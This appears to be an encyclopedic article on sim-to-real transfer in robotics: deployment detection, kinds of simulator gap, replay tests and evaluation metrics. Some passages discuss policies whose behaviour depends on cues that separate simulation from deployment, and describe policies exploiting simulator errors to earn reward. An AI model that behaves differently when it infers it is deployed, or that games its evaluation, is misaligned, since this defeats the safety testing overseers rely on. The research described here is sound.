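# Sim-to-real shift and whether a policy trained in simulation can tell that it is deployed

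## Simulation training and what it means to detect deployment

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot, vehicle or software agent in a computer simulation and then using it in the real world. Engineers train in simulation because it is cheap and fast, and because simulated crashes damage nothing. Training produces a policy, which is a learned rule that maps the system's current observation, and sometimes its past observations and actions, to an action. No simulator copies the world exactly, so the policy is deployed in a setting somewhat different from the one it was trained in. These differences, and the change in performance they cause, are usually called the sim-to-real gap.

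Roboticists have mostly asked how to make a policy work despite the gap between simulation and reality. Whether the policy can tell that it has been deployed is a separate question, and "tell" can mean several things that are easy to confuse.

### A robot that pushes a puck

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a policy to push a puck across a table to a target with a seven-jointed robot arm. The policy receives 52 numbers (joint positions and velocities, the gripper's position, and the puck's position and motion) and the target's location. It returns seven joint angles for the arm to move towards.

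Training runs in episodes, which are practice attempts that each last 100 decisions, or about four seconds. At the start of each episode, the simulator puts the arm in a default pose and picks random positions for the puck and the target. After each decision, the policy earns a reward of 0 if the puck is close enough to the target and −1 if it is not. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward.

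Peng and colleagues also varied the simulator's physics from one episode to the next, randomising 95 parameters, including the puck's mass (0.1 to 0.4 kg) and friction (0.1 to 5). Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's appearance or physics during training so that the policy works across a wide range of conditions. The policy never receives the friction value, but it could in principle infer it from its internal memory of past states and actions, since a puck that stops sooner than expected is probably on a rough table. Estimating physical parameters from observed behaviour is called system identification.

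Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) define deployment in *Position* as integrating a trained policy into its intended operating environment, where it makes real decisions. Most developers freeze the policy at that point, a practice Behdin and colleagues call train-then-fix. A frozen policy with a memory can still adjust within an episode, because its memory keeps changing even though the learned rule does not.

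On the real arm, the policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, compared with 91% in simulation. A memoryless policy trained on the same randomised physics fell from 83% in simulation to 67% on the real arm, and a memoryless policy trained without randomisation failed all ten of its real trials. The trial counts are small, but ten failures out of ten are unlikely to be luck. *Model-Based Adaptive Precision Control for Tabletop Planar Pushing Under Uncertain Dynamics* (2025) repeats the basic result with a model trained entirely on simulated pushes, again with randomised friction and mass, that worked on a real robot with no further training.

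### Two decision processes

Sim-to-real shift is normally described with two decision processes, one for the simulator (subscript *s*) and one for the real world (subscript *r*). Both have the same five kinds of parts, and any of these can differ between the two.

| Part | Simulator | World | For the pushing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | $S_s$ | $S_r$ | Everything that bears on what happens next: arm pose, puck position, speeds |
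| Observations | $O_s$ | $O_r$ | The readings that a given state produces, noise included |
| Transitions | $P_s$ | $P_r$ | How far and which way the puck slides after a given push |
| Rewards | $R_s$ | $R_r$ | 0 near the target and −1 elsewhere; a real owner may also mind scratches |
| Starting conditions | $\rho_s$ | $\rho_r$ | Where the puck lies at first |

Papers differ on which parts they allow to vary between simulation and reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) mainly emphasizes transitions and observations. *Skill Transfer and Discovery for Sim-to-Real Learning* (2024) lets transitions, rewards and starting conditions vary. In *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026), the states themselves differ because the simulator uses a reduced version of the real state. The omitted information acts as a hidden variable, and correcting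 the simulator requires the history of past states as well as the current one.

Distributional shift is a difference between the data a policy was trained on and the data it receives in use, and it can start in any of the five parts. Two kinds are observation shift, where the same underlying situation produces different readings, images or text, and dynamics shift, where the same action in the same state has different consequences.

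The notation also shows which differences can leave a trace. Write $z_t$ for the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $h_t$ for the history so far. The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ under policy $\pi$ is then

$$p(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho(s_0)\prod_{t} O(z_t \mid s_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\;P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

This is the formula in Peng and colleagues with an observation term added. The policy $\pi$ is the same in both settings, so any statistical difference between simulated and real episodes must come from the starting conditions, the observations, the transitions or the underlying states. The formula has no reward term, so changing what an episode is worth does not change the episode unless the policy observes the reward. The pushing policy does not observe it, so its 52 inputs would be the same even if every missed push on the real table cost someone a thousand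 dollars.

A small difference in transitions can also affect later steps. Each action helps determine the next state, and so the next observation and the next action. If a puck slides a centimetre too far, the arm ends up in a slightly unusual position, and its next push is slightly unusual too.

Aljalbout and colleagues measure how much the simulated and real processes differ separately from how much that difference affects performance. For dynamics, their reality gap is the average divergence between simulated and real next-state distributions over the states and actions that occur in reality. Their performance gap is $|J_s(\pi) - J_r(\pi)|$, where $J$ is the total reward a policy can expect, with later rewards discounted. The pushing robot has a large reality gap but a small performance gap. When Peng and colleagues sent the same target trajectory to the simulated and the real arm, the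 joints followed visibly different paths, yet the policy's success rates in simulation and reality differed by two percentage points.

The notation also applies to agents other than robots. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, use it for language models that call software tools, where the observation is text and the transition is the tool's response.

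### Novelty, domain and deployment

Three abilities are relevant to whether a policy can detect deployment. Novelty detection is noticing that data differ from the training data, without knowing why. Domain recognition is telling simulated data from real data after seeing examples or descriptions of both. Deployment inference is the policy concluding that its actions now have real effects, or that training has ended.

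Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" inconsistently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, reserves it for samples that fall outside every training category. That definition works for photographs of animals but poorly for pucks, which aren't sorted into categories. In reinforcement learning, the data have no class labels, and according to *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers often use "out-of-distribution detection" and "anomaly detection" interchangeably. The broader sense, which doesn't depend on categories, is more useful here.

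A novelty detector for a policy typically learns from normal episodes how the state should change after each action, and raises an alarm when the prediction fails. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a large error may mean the transition is abnormal or just hard to predict. An alarm may also be unrelated to the environment. They cite a detector that scored 0.90 (0.5 is chance) when its readings after a fault were compared with other readings regardless of timing. It scored 0.54 when they were compared with readings from a fault-free twin run at the same moment of the episode. Most of the detector's apparent skill came from drift in its readings during the episode.

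Suppose the pushing robot has such a detector. For simplicity, suppose also that training used a single friction coefficient, 0.16, and that everything else about the simulator is right. Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016) measured this coefficient in *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed* for a steel block on a new sheet of Delrin, a hard plastic. The robot is then fully deployed at a new Delrin table. On the first day, the detector does not signal a change, because the puck slides just as it did in simulation.

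Sliding polishes the plastic, though. Yu and colleagues found that after 100 passes the coefficient of friction had dropped by 22%, to about 0.12. The detector eventually goes off, even though the robot has been in the real world all along and only the table has changed. The alarm is a decent indicator of wear, but it is useless for detecting deployment, because a simulator with its friction set to 0.12 would also trigger it.

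Peng and colleagues tried something close to this on the real arm by attaching a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which reduced friction and complicated the contact. The policy succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as without the packet. Both conditions were real, so any adjustment the policy made between them was to the puck, not to being deployed. Lower friction may not even have been new to the policy, which was trained on friction coefficients from 0.1 to 5. Coefficients from different simulators and laboratories are not strictly comparable, but the averages Yu and colleagues measured on new and worn surfaces, from 0.12 to 0.29, all fall within that range.

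The same confusion occurs outside robotics. In industrial inspection, a new camera or different lighting can make a detector classify normal parts as novel. *Subject Information Extraction for Novelty Detection with Domain Shifts* (2025) addresses this problem.

A policy trained only in simulation cannot infer that an input is real from the fact that it is unfamiliar. If every training episode were labeled 0 for simulated and 1 for real, the label would be 0 for all one hundred million samples, and a learning algorithm can learn nothing from a constant label. Real tables, worn tables, broken sensors and badly configured simulators would all fall outside the one class the policy has seen. Domain recognition requires a second class, or at least a description of one. A language model's training text may well include such descriptions, but the puck pusher's 52 numbers do not.

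Some robot policies are trained on simulated and real demonstrations together, which is known as co-training. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained policies this way to push a T-shaped block in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*. These policies learned what real camera images look like, but that is not enough to infer deployment. They received real images both during training and after it, so recognising an image as real does not establish that training has ended.

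A policy's actions can also have real effects while it is still being trained. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day and feeds users' responses back into training on a cycle of one and a half to two hours. Conversely, a finished policy on a simulated test bench is no longer being trained, but its actions have no real effects. Anyone who claims that a policy has detected deployment should say whether they mean it has detected that its actions have real effects or that its training has ended.

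### Evidence, representation and use

Whether a policy can tell simulation from reality breaks down into three questions, best taken in order.

Does the data that reaches the policy contain evidence of the difference between simulation and reality? Poor rendering of the table's wood grain is irrelevant to a policy that receives joint angles and puck coordinates, but it may be decisive for one that receives camera images. The usual test is to train a separate model, called a domain classifier, to label data as simulated or real.

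Evidence in the input may be lost on the way through the network. To test whether a policy represents the difference between simulation and the real world, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the policy's internal activations as its input. Wei and colleagues probed four of their co-trained policies and identified the domain with 100% accuracy just after the images had been encoded, and with 74% to 93% accuracy at the last layer before the action.

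A probe can show that a policy has information about whether it is in simulation or the real world, but not that its behaviour depends on that information. The direct test is to change the cue and watch what the policy does. Wei and colleagues did a version of this, using a second simulator in place of the real world. When the two settings had different physics, training on data without the visual difference lowered the success rate, and adding an explicit label for the setting restored it. When the physics matched, removing the visual difference helped. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view on other manipulation tasks, arguing that a co-trained policy has to keep the domains distinguishable to adapt its actions to the real one.

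The order has a mathematical basis. Let $D$ be the domain, $X$ the policy's input, $H$ its internal activations and $A$ its action, and let $I$ be mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one variable narrows down another. If the domain affects the action only through the input, and the input affects it only through those activations, then

$$I(D;A) \le I(D;H) \le I(D;X).$$

A policy can represent whether it is deployed only if its inputs contain evidence of deployment, and it can use that information only if it represents it. But it may not represent the evidence it receives, or use what it represents. A failed test doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a poor classifier or probe can miss it.

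A policy can behave differently in simulation and reality without using any information about which one it is in. For example, it might push harder on rough tables and more gently on slick ones in both settings. If the real table is rougher than the simulated one, the policy's actions will differ because of friction, not because it is deployed. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison that holds friction constant and varies the domain cue.

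The answers affect performance. If the right push differs between simulator and table, a co-trained policy that cannot tell them apart will sometimes make the wrong one. A policy trained only in simulation, with no novelty detector, will keep acting outside its training conditions and give no warning.

Differences between simulation and deployment matter at least as much for testing as for training. A safety test in simulation uses a policy's behaviour there to predict its behaviour in deployment. That prediction can fail even if the policy doesn't detect the change, because, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. It can also fail because the policy's behaviour depends on cues that distinguish simulation from deployment, which is the possibility that worries people who write about deceptive AI systems. More accurate physics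 would help with the exploited errors but would do little for a policy whose behaviour depends on how the images look, and a tester who had improved only the physics would have no reason to notice that dependence.

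## How simulators differ from the real world

Simulated and real episodes can differ in what the sensors report, how objects move, how motors respond to commands, and which situations come up. A simulator may also count a result as a success when it would be a failure in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues, whose survey first appeared in 2025, sort the causes into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design, and give a typical symptom for most of them. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists four gaps: dynamics, observation, distribution (the range of situations) and objective (the definition of success).

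These differences affect a policy's inputs at different times, if at all. Wrong lighting affects the first camera image. Wrong friction doesn't affect the inputs until the robot touches something, and a wrong success criterion usually doesn't affect them at all. The inputs therefore provide more evidence of whether the policy is in simulation at some points in an episode than at others.

### Cameras and other sensors

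Many fast simulators render images as if through an ideal pinhole. Real cameras add lens flare and colour fringes, and many have a rolling shutter, which records the image one row at a time. If a frame takes 20 milliseconds to record, a table leg passing at half a metre per second moves a centimetre between the top row and the bottom row, so it appears to lean. Depth cameras, which measure distance, often return nothing from shiny or transparent surfaces, so a drinking glass with a clean outline in simulation may be a patch of missing data in the real world. Simulators are particularly weak at touch, because many touch sensors use optics to track how a soft pad deforms, and simulators reproduce both the optics and the deformation only roughly.

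Simulated noise is also too simple. Simulators commonly add independent random errors with a fixed spread, whereas real errors depend on distance, surface, temperature and motion, and successive errors tend to be similar. Averaging 25 readings cuts the typical error to a fifth if the errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it if the readings all share the same error. A policy with memory that learned in simulation to smooth its readings may therefore gain much less from smoothing on the real robot.

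An observation gap typically makes a robot perform a sensible movement in the wrong place, or fail only under certain lighting or with certain materials. Engineers find the gap by putting the real and simulated robots in the same state and comparing the readings. They can easily check the noise by recording a motionless scene for a minute, since any change in the readings must come from the sensor or the lighting.

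### Friction, contact and deformation

Real surfaces stick, slip and separate, and the friction between them varies with speed. To save computing time, simulators reduce contact to a few points, treat surfaces as springs with dampers, or simplify the friction law. In the standard law, friction resists a push equally in every direction up to a limit, so the permitted forces form a cone. Some simulators replace the cone with a pyramid, whose flat sides make the equations easier to solve. A four-sided pyramid fitted inside the cone gives up to 29% too little friction in the directions between its edges. Because of this approximation, a simulated puck would slide more easily in some directions than in others.

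Simulators also check for contact only at discrete moments. At 240 steps per second, a fingertip moving at half a metre per second travels about 2 mm between checks. The fingertip may already be inside the object when the simulator registers a collision, and the simulator then pushes the two apart with a force that has no real-world counterpart.

Most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, although real robot links bend and vibrate under load. These simulators are missing a mechanism, which is a different kind of error from a wrong friction value. *Physical AI* gives the example of a soft gripper pad: no choice of parameters can repair a model that leaves it out. To tell the two kinds of error apart, engineers fit the parameters on one set of motions, then test the simulator at speeds, loads and contact points not used in the fit. If no parameter values work across all of them,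 a mechanism is probably missing.

Motions provide information about a physical property only if the property affects them. Controlled pushes help measure friction, and lifting a load helps measure inertia, but a grasp that never slips provides almost no information about sliding friction.

### Motors, power and timing

If a policy chooses joint angles, a low-level controller converts them into electrical commands, and the motors convert those into torque. Most simulators model motors as delivering torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command. Real motors take time to respond, and they saturate, meaning that the torque stops rising once they reach a current or voltage limit. A mobile robot's battery voltage also drops under load, which lowers the voltage limit, so a legged robot may have less torque than it had in simulation when it tries to jump.

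Gears have backlash, or slack between the teeth. When a motor reverses, it turns through the slack before the joint moves. A tenth of a degree of slack at the shoulder shifts the fingertip of an 80 cm arm by 1.4 mm, enough to matter when the robot is fitting a peg into a tight hole.

Delay matters more as the robot moves faster. The puck-pushing policy of Peng and colleagues makes a decision about every 40 milliseconds. A gripper moving at half a metre per second covers 2 cm in that time, so the scene has already changed when a command arrives one decision late. Real robots also lose data packets, and many respond by slowing to a safe stop, which simulators almost never include. Manufacturers may build filters and protective limits into the controller, where users cannot inspect them.

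Diagnosing delay, backlash or saturation requires time-stamped records of both the command and the resulting motion. Fast reversals are the most useful test, and slow movement through empty space reveals little. A constant time offset between command and motion indicates delay, a pause at each reversal indicates backlash, and a flattened peak indicates saturation.

### Objects, people and the definition of success

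A simulator can have accurate physics and still present the wrong situations. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) reports a policy that picked up a bottle in all 24 real trials but succeeded only 22% of the time with a carrot. Both objects were real, so better physics for the bottle would not have helped. Breaking results down by object, layout and starting position can reveal such a gap, whereas an average over mostly bottle trials would hide the failures with the carrot.

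People are especially hard to simulate. Simulated pedestrians usually follow preset patterns with a few basic reactions. If they always step aside, a delivery robot can learn to drive straight at people because it is efficient. Tests with real people who hesitate or don't notice the robot would expose this habit, but those tests need a safety driver or a very slow robot.

A simulator's success criterion can be wrong even when the rest of the simulation is accurate. *Physical AI* describes a simulated insertion task in which a part counts as installed once it reaches the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. Yu, Huey and colleagues observed a worse case in a task that required placing a plate in a dish rack. One policy learned to move the rack until its centre was close enough to the target region, without putting the plate in it. It scored 67.5% in simulation and failed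 all 20 real trials. Developers can find such errors by inspecting episodes that the simulator counted as successes and checking whether the physical result would be acceptable. They can then correct the criterion.

### The replay test

Success rates mix all these causes together. To examine the mechanics alone, engineers run a replay test. They record a sequence of commands, start the simulator and the hardware from the same state, run the same commands on both without corrections, and compare the two trajectories. Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error over $T$ steps as

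$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\right\rVert^2,$$

the average squared distance between simulated and real states. A state often combines angles, positions and speeds, so the result depends on how the tester weights them.

In *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline for Training and Deployment of Chunk-Based VLA Manipulation*, Kappel, Grislain and colleagues (2026) replayed 200 simulated cube pushes on a real arm, with 64 actions in each. The real gripper's path deviated from the simulated path by 0.93 cm on average. The largest deviation in each trajectory averaged 2.77 cm during the approach to the cube and 3.30 cm during contact. All 200 pushes succeeded. Kappel and colleagues attribute the rise during contact mainly to the cube's mass and the table's friction, which they had not measured, but note that the arm's tracking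 near the table may have contributed.

That explanation is plausible but only weakly tested. The measurements cover the gripper's motion but not the cube's. A stiff controller keeps the gripper close to its commanded path whatever the cube does, so the measurements would hardly change even if every cube slid too far after a push. A replay meant to test friction should also measure the object's motion.

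A large replay error may come from how data are defined or recorded rather than from bad physics. *FactoryBench* (2026) compares 1,155 real and simulated episodes of a six-jointed UR3 arm as it moves parts. The median error was 2.83 degrees for the joints and about 13 mm for tool position, but 149 degrees (2,605 milliradians) for tool orientation. Six joints that are each off by 2.83 degrees can turn the tool by at most about 17 degrees, so most of the orientation error probably comes from a mismatch in how the two systems define or record orientation.

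*R2S-Eval* (2026) reports that a slight error in an object's starting position can change when contact occurs and make a trajectory that succeeded in the real world fail in simulation. Its replay procedure makes up to eight attempts, shifting the object by up to a centimetre along each axis and rotating it, and stops at the first success. This is a reasonable way to produce matching recordings, but it would be a lenient test of a simulator, because if each attempt had a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one of eight independent attempts would succeed 83% of the time.

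Replay can also compare outcomes instead of paths. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) replays the commands that policies issued on a real robot. Simulation and reality agreed on success or failure in 765 of 897 episodes, or 85%. The 132 disagreements split evenly between false successes and false failures. When the robot packed a soft toy, however, false successes were more common, probably because the simulator simplified contact or friction.

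### What replay misses

Replaying a recording does not run the policy, so it cannot reveal a problem with the camera images. Kappel and colleagues trained a policy on their 200 real recordings, and it succeeded in only 6 of 20 trials even though every replay had worked. They suspect they had too few demonstrations and that the lighting had changed, but their experiment could not separate the two effects.

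A comparison of paths can also leave out timing errors. Kappel and colleagues compare the shapes of the paths and ignore when the arm reached each point. An arm that followed the right path half a second late would receive a perfect score, although that delay could make a policy that responds to its observations fail.

The choice of what to replay also matters. *SceneRig* (2026) uses recordings of a remotely operated robot arm and replays the arm's actual motion rather than the operator's commands. This is a good way to isolate objects and contacts, but it discards any lag between command and motion. Replaying the commands keeps the lag but makes the cause of an error harder to identify, because different combinations of motor strength, payload and controller settings can produce almost identical trajectories.

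Kappel and colleagues consider open-loop replay meaningful only for tasks slow enough that momentum hardly matters. In faster or less stable tasks, two runs of the same commands on the same hardware may diverge. Replaying the commands several times on the real robot gives a baseline, since a simulator should not have to match the real runs more closely than they match each other.

*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) uses a related closed-loop test. The robot plans with a learned model that predicts the result of each skill, such as which objects will end up on which table. When a prediction fails, the system rebuilds the scene in simulation and runs the skill again. If the simulated result matches the real one, the learned model was wrong; otherwise, the system records a sim-to-real gap. This separates a bad prediction from a bad simulation, but an error in rebuilding the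 scene would also count as a gap.

### How a small error grows

With a policy in control, an error at one step changes the input at the next. Take the puck again, and suppose that unmodelled friction moves it 0.1 mm to the left during each push. After one push, the policy observes a puck that is slightly off-centre. The gripper then touches it off-centre, which can drive it further left, and the friction adds another 0.1 mm. If $e_t$ is the offset at step $t$ and $\delta$ is the new error at each step, a simple model is

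$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + \delta.$$

The factor $a$ reflects both the physics and the policy's response. If the policy steers back and removes a tenth of the offset at each step, then $a = 0.9$ and the offset levels off at 1 mm. If nothing corrects or amplifies the offset, $a = 1$ and it reaches 1 cm after 100 steps. If each push enlarges the offset by 5%, $a = 1.05$ and the formula gives 26 cm after 100 steps, although the puck would have left the gripper well before then.

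The simulator's error per step is the same in all three cases. Replay error therefore predicts performance poorly, because replay removes the policy's corrections, which account for much of $a$. Feedback can make a policy work on the real system even if it was trained in a crude simulator, as apparently happened with the puck-pushing policy of Peng and colleagues.

Feedback only helps if the policy responds well in the states it reaches, and larger offsets lead to less familiar states. *Physical AI* gives a worst-case bound for this, due to Ross and Bagnell (2010), for policies that imitate an expert. Let the policy err with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps in states the expert would visit, and let each bad step cost at most 1. In the worst case, one error at step $t$ spoils all the remaining steps, so the expected extra cost is at most about

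$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of $T$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the bound is about 5 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step. If the policy could always recover within three steps, the total would be at most 0.3. The bound concerns errors of imitation, but an error introduced by a simulator can compound in the same way.

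### Why optimisation finds simulator errors

So far the errors have been accidents that the policy runs into. Reinforcement learning makes some of them more likely, because it searches for whatever earns the most reward in simulation. Write the simulated return of a policy as

$$J_s(\pi)=J_r(\pi)+b(\pi),$$

where $J_r$ is its real return and $b$ is the amount by which the simulator overrates it. Training raises $J_s$, and it can do so by improving real performance or by finding a policy with a larger $b$.

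Picking the policy that scores best in simulation tends to overestimate its real performance, even if the simulator is right on average. If 1,000 policies all succeed 40% of the time in reality, and their simulated success rates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the top scorer would show a success rate of about 72%. Training finds simulator errors more effectively than selection does, because once an error earns reward, the algorithm adjusts the policy to exploit it more often.

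Yu, Huey and colleagues illustrate the problem with an arm reaching for a light bulb. A real barrier, missing from the simulator, blocks the direct route. A policy trained on real demonstrations goes around the barrier slowly, while one trained in simulation without constraints learns the direct route and sends the arm into the barrier.

They also outline a proof, using an example with five states, that the optimal path in simulation can be impossible to follow in reality. The shortest simulated route to the goal passes through a state where the real robot gets stuck. Suppose the safe route takes three steps and the shortcut two, with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount of 0.99 for each step after the first. The safe route is then worth 0.98 and the shortcut 0.99. The optimal simulated policy takes the shortcut to gain 0.01, but earns nothing in reality. The proof establishes only that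 such cases exist, and how often they occur would have to be measured.

Yu, Huey and colleagues used a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand on eight tasks, including screwing in a light bulb and pushing a ball into a goal. For each task, they trained a base policy on 90 to 170 human demonstrations and then tried to improve it in simulation with several methods. Their own method, SCORE, limits training to actions that the base policy could already produce (a support constraint), although the main version also allows small corrections.

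| Further training in simulation | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Unconstrained (FPO) | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for departing from demonstrations (RialTo) | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Small corrections to the base policy (Residual RL) | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Support constraint with small corrections (SCORE) | 76.2% | 89.9% |

The simulated tests used a wider range of conditions than the real ones, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The changes within each column are more informative. Unconstrained training raised simulated success by 60 percentage points and lowered real success by 20.

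In simulation, the unconstrained policy screwed in the light bulb 99.8% of the time. On the real hand, it succeeded in only 3 of 8 trials because it twisted so hard that it pulled the stand off the table. In the ball task, it learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that depended on the simulator's contact model. It succeeded 91.1% of the time in simulation but in only 3 of 15 real trials.

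Some failures were not exploits, since unconstrained training never succeeded on two of the eight tasks even in simulation. The pattern remains across the other six, where its success rate averaged 82% in simulation and 24% in reality, while the base policy averaged 40% in reality. There were only 8 to 24 real trials per task, and the researchers were comparing their own method with rivals, although they tried 150 configurations of the unconstrained method.

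The comparison with SCORE is strong evidence that the simulator's errors alone were not enough to cause the failures. Both methods started from the same base policies and trained in simulation, but SCORE was less able to enter situations where the simulator was wrong. A penalty for departing from the demonstrations was harder to tune. On one task, a weak penalty allowed a dangerous strategy and a strong one preserved the base policy's mistakes. The best setting reached a 60% success rate in the real world, compared with 100% for SCORE.

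A replay test on ordinary trajectories can miss the simulator errors that a policy learns to exploit. A simulator may reproduce every human demonstration accurately and still be badly wrong about what happens when the robot strikes the table, which no demonstrator would make it do. The test therefore has to include trajectories from the trained policy, replayed with force limits on the hardware.

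Different mismatches between a simulator and the real world can produce the same error. A real robot arm may overshoot because its motor responds more slowly, its camera images arrive later, or it has less friction than in the simulation.

| Gap | Typical symptom | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering and sensor noise | Sensible movements in the wrong place; failures under certain lights or with shiny objects | Compare readings from matched states; record a motionless scene |
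| Friction, contact and deformation | Unexpected slipping, jamming or overshoot | Replay identical commands and measure the object's motion; repeat at new speeds and loads |
| Motor delay, backlash and saturation | Sluggish tracking, jitter near standstill, weak fast movements | Record commands and motion during fast reversals and under load |
| Control timing and communication | Jerky or unstable motion, sudden freezing | Measure the delay from sensing to movement; compare trajectories without aligning their times |
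| Range of objects, tasks and people | Failures concentrated on particular objects, layouts or behaviours | Break results down by condition |
| Success criteria | Simulated successes that would be unacceptable in reality | Inspect the episodes counted as successes and compare them with physical outcomes |
| Exploited simulator errors | Simulated success rises during training while real success stalls or falls | Replay the trained policy's own trajectories on hardware with force limits |

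## Measuring the size of the gap

Replay tests and matched sensor readings locate particular errors in a simulator. A team choosing between policies for its robot needs a cruder measure of how far it can trust the simulated scores. Researchers mostly report three numbers: the drop in success rate from simulation to reality, the correlation between simulated and real scores across policies, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which penalises wrong rankings.

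### Three measures on a small example

Suppose policy $i$ succeeds at rate $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ in reality. The drop is the signed performance gap $x_i - y_i$, so a positive drop means the simulated score was too high.

The correlation needs several policies. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}},$$

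where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average scores. It equals 1 if the plotted scores lie on a rising straight line, and it is near 0 if there is no linear relation between them.

MMRV looks only at order. For each policy, take the other policies that simulation and reality rank differently relative to it, and find the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. *SimFoundry* (2026), which reports the measure alongside $r$, averages these worst cases over the $N$ policies:

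$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|y_i-y_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(x_i<x_j)\neq(y_i<y_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the two orders disagree and 0 if they agree. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore costs almost nothing.

Here are four invented policies, scored in reality and in three invented simulators.

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
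| A | 70% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| D | 20% | 30% | 0% | 35% |
| Average drop (points) | | 15 | −20 | 0 |
| Correlation $r$ | | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| MMRV | | 0.05 | 0 | 0.125 |

For simulator 1, the drops are 20, 30, 0 and 10 points, which average 15. The simulated scores differ from their average of 65 by 25, 15, −5 and −35, and the real scores differ from their average of 50 by 20, 0, 10 and −30. The products of these differences sum to 1,500, and their squares sum to 2,100 for the simulated scores and 1,400 for the real ones, so $r = 1500/\sqrt{2100 \times 1400} = 0.87$. Simulator 1 ranks only B and C in the wrong order, and their real scores are 10 points apart. B and C therefore contribute 0.10 each, A and D contribute 0, and the average of the four is 0.05.

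Simulator 2 has the largest average error but is the best of the three for choosing a policy, because it is wrong by the same amount for every policy. It would be a poor guide to whether policy A meets a requirement of 60% success. Simulator 3 has an average drop of zero only because its errors cancel, and a team relying on it would pick B, which is third best of the four in reality.

Correlation depends heavily on which policies are compared. If the team drops the weak policy D from simulator 1, $r$ falls from 0.87 to 0.33, although the simulator hasn't changed. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced MMRV partly because, when policies perform about equally well, small differences in real-world performance, often just noise, can change $r$ drastically. The other reason was that $r$ measures how well a straight line fits the results, while a team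 choosing a policy only needs the simulator to rank the policies correctly.

Combining tasks can raise $r$ as well. Suppose two policies have real-world success rates of 80% and 90% on an easy task and 10% and 20% on a hard one, and a simulator swaps the two policies' scores on each task. The simulator ranks the policies in the wrong order on both tasks, but the correlation over all four points is 0.96 because it gets the difficulty of the tasks right. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for transferring skills from human demonstrations to robots, computes its correlations over 16 pairs of method and task, so this effect may raise them somewhat. It computes MMRV separately for each task, which avoids the problem.

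Noise in the real trials also affects all three measures. With 15 trials and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 13 percentage points. A test with 15 trials each would put B and C in the wrong order nearly a quarter of the time, and MMRV would then penalise a simulator that had ranked them correctly. Reducing the standard error of the difference between B and C to 5 points takes about 200 real trials per policy, and simulation is supposed to avoid the need for that many.

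### Results for navigation, manipulation, walking and driving

A single simulator setting can greatly affect how well simulated results predict real ones. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) took policies that drive a small wheeled robot to given coordinates and tested them in a real environment and a virtual replica of it. Under the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. In that version of the simulator, a robot that hit a wall slid along it. With sliding turned off, the correlation was 0.844.

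Kadian and colleagues found the better settings by searching for a high correlation, so 0.844 partly reflects how well the search went. Testing the settings on new policies would be fairer. The explanation is still believable, because *Out of the Box* (2021) also found that navigation agents trained in simulation often exploited this flaw to slide along walls.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* took policies trained on real data and tested them in simulated scenes, the reverse of the usual direction. Its suite of scenes, SIMPLER, covers two robot setups and eight families of manipulation tasks. More than 1,500 paired evaluations showed strong correlations between simulated and real performance, without an exact digital copy of each scene. The main work went into matching the simulator's images and robot control to the real ones.

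In late 2025, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation* still gave poor correlation between simulated and real results as the main reason simulation was much less common for evaluating policies than for training them. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports poor correlation for current general-purpose policies, and points out that benchmarks covering many scenarios tend to sacrifice realistic physics, images and geometry.

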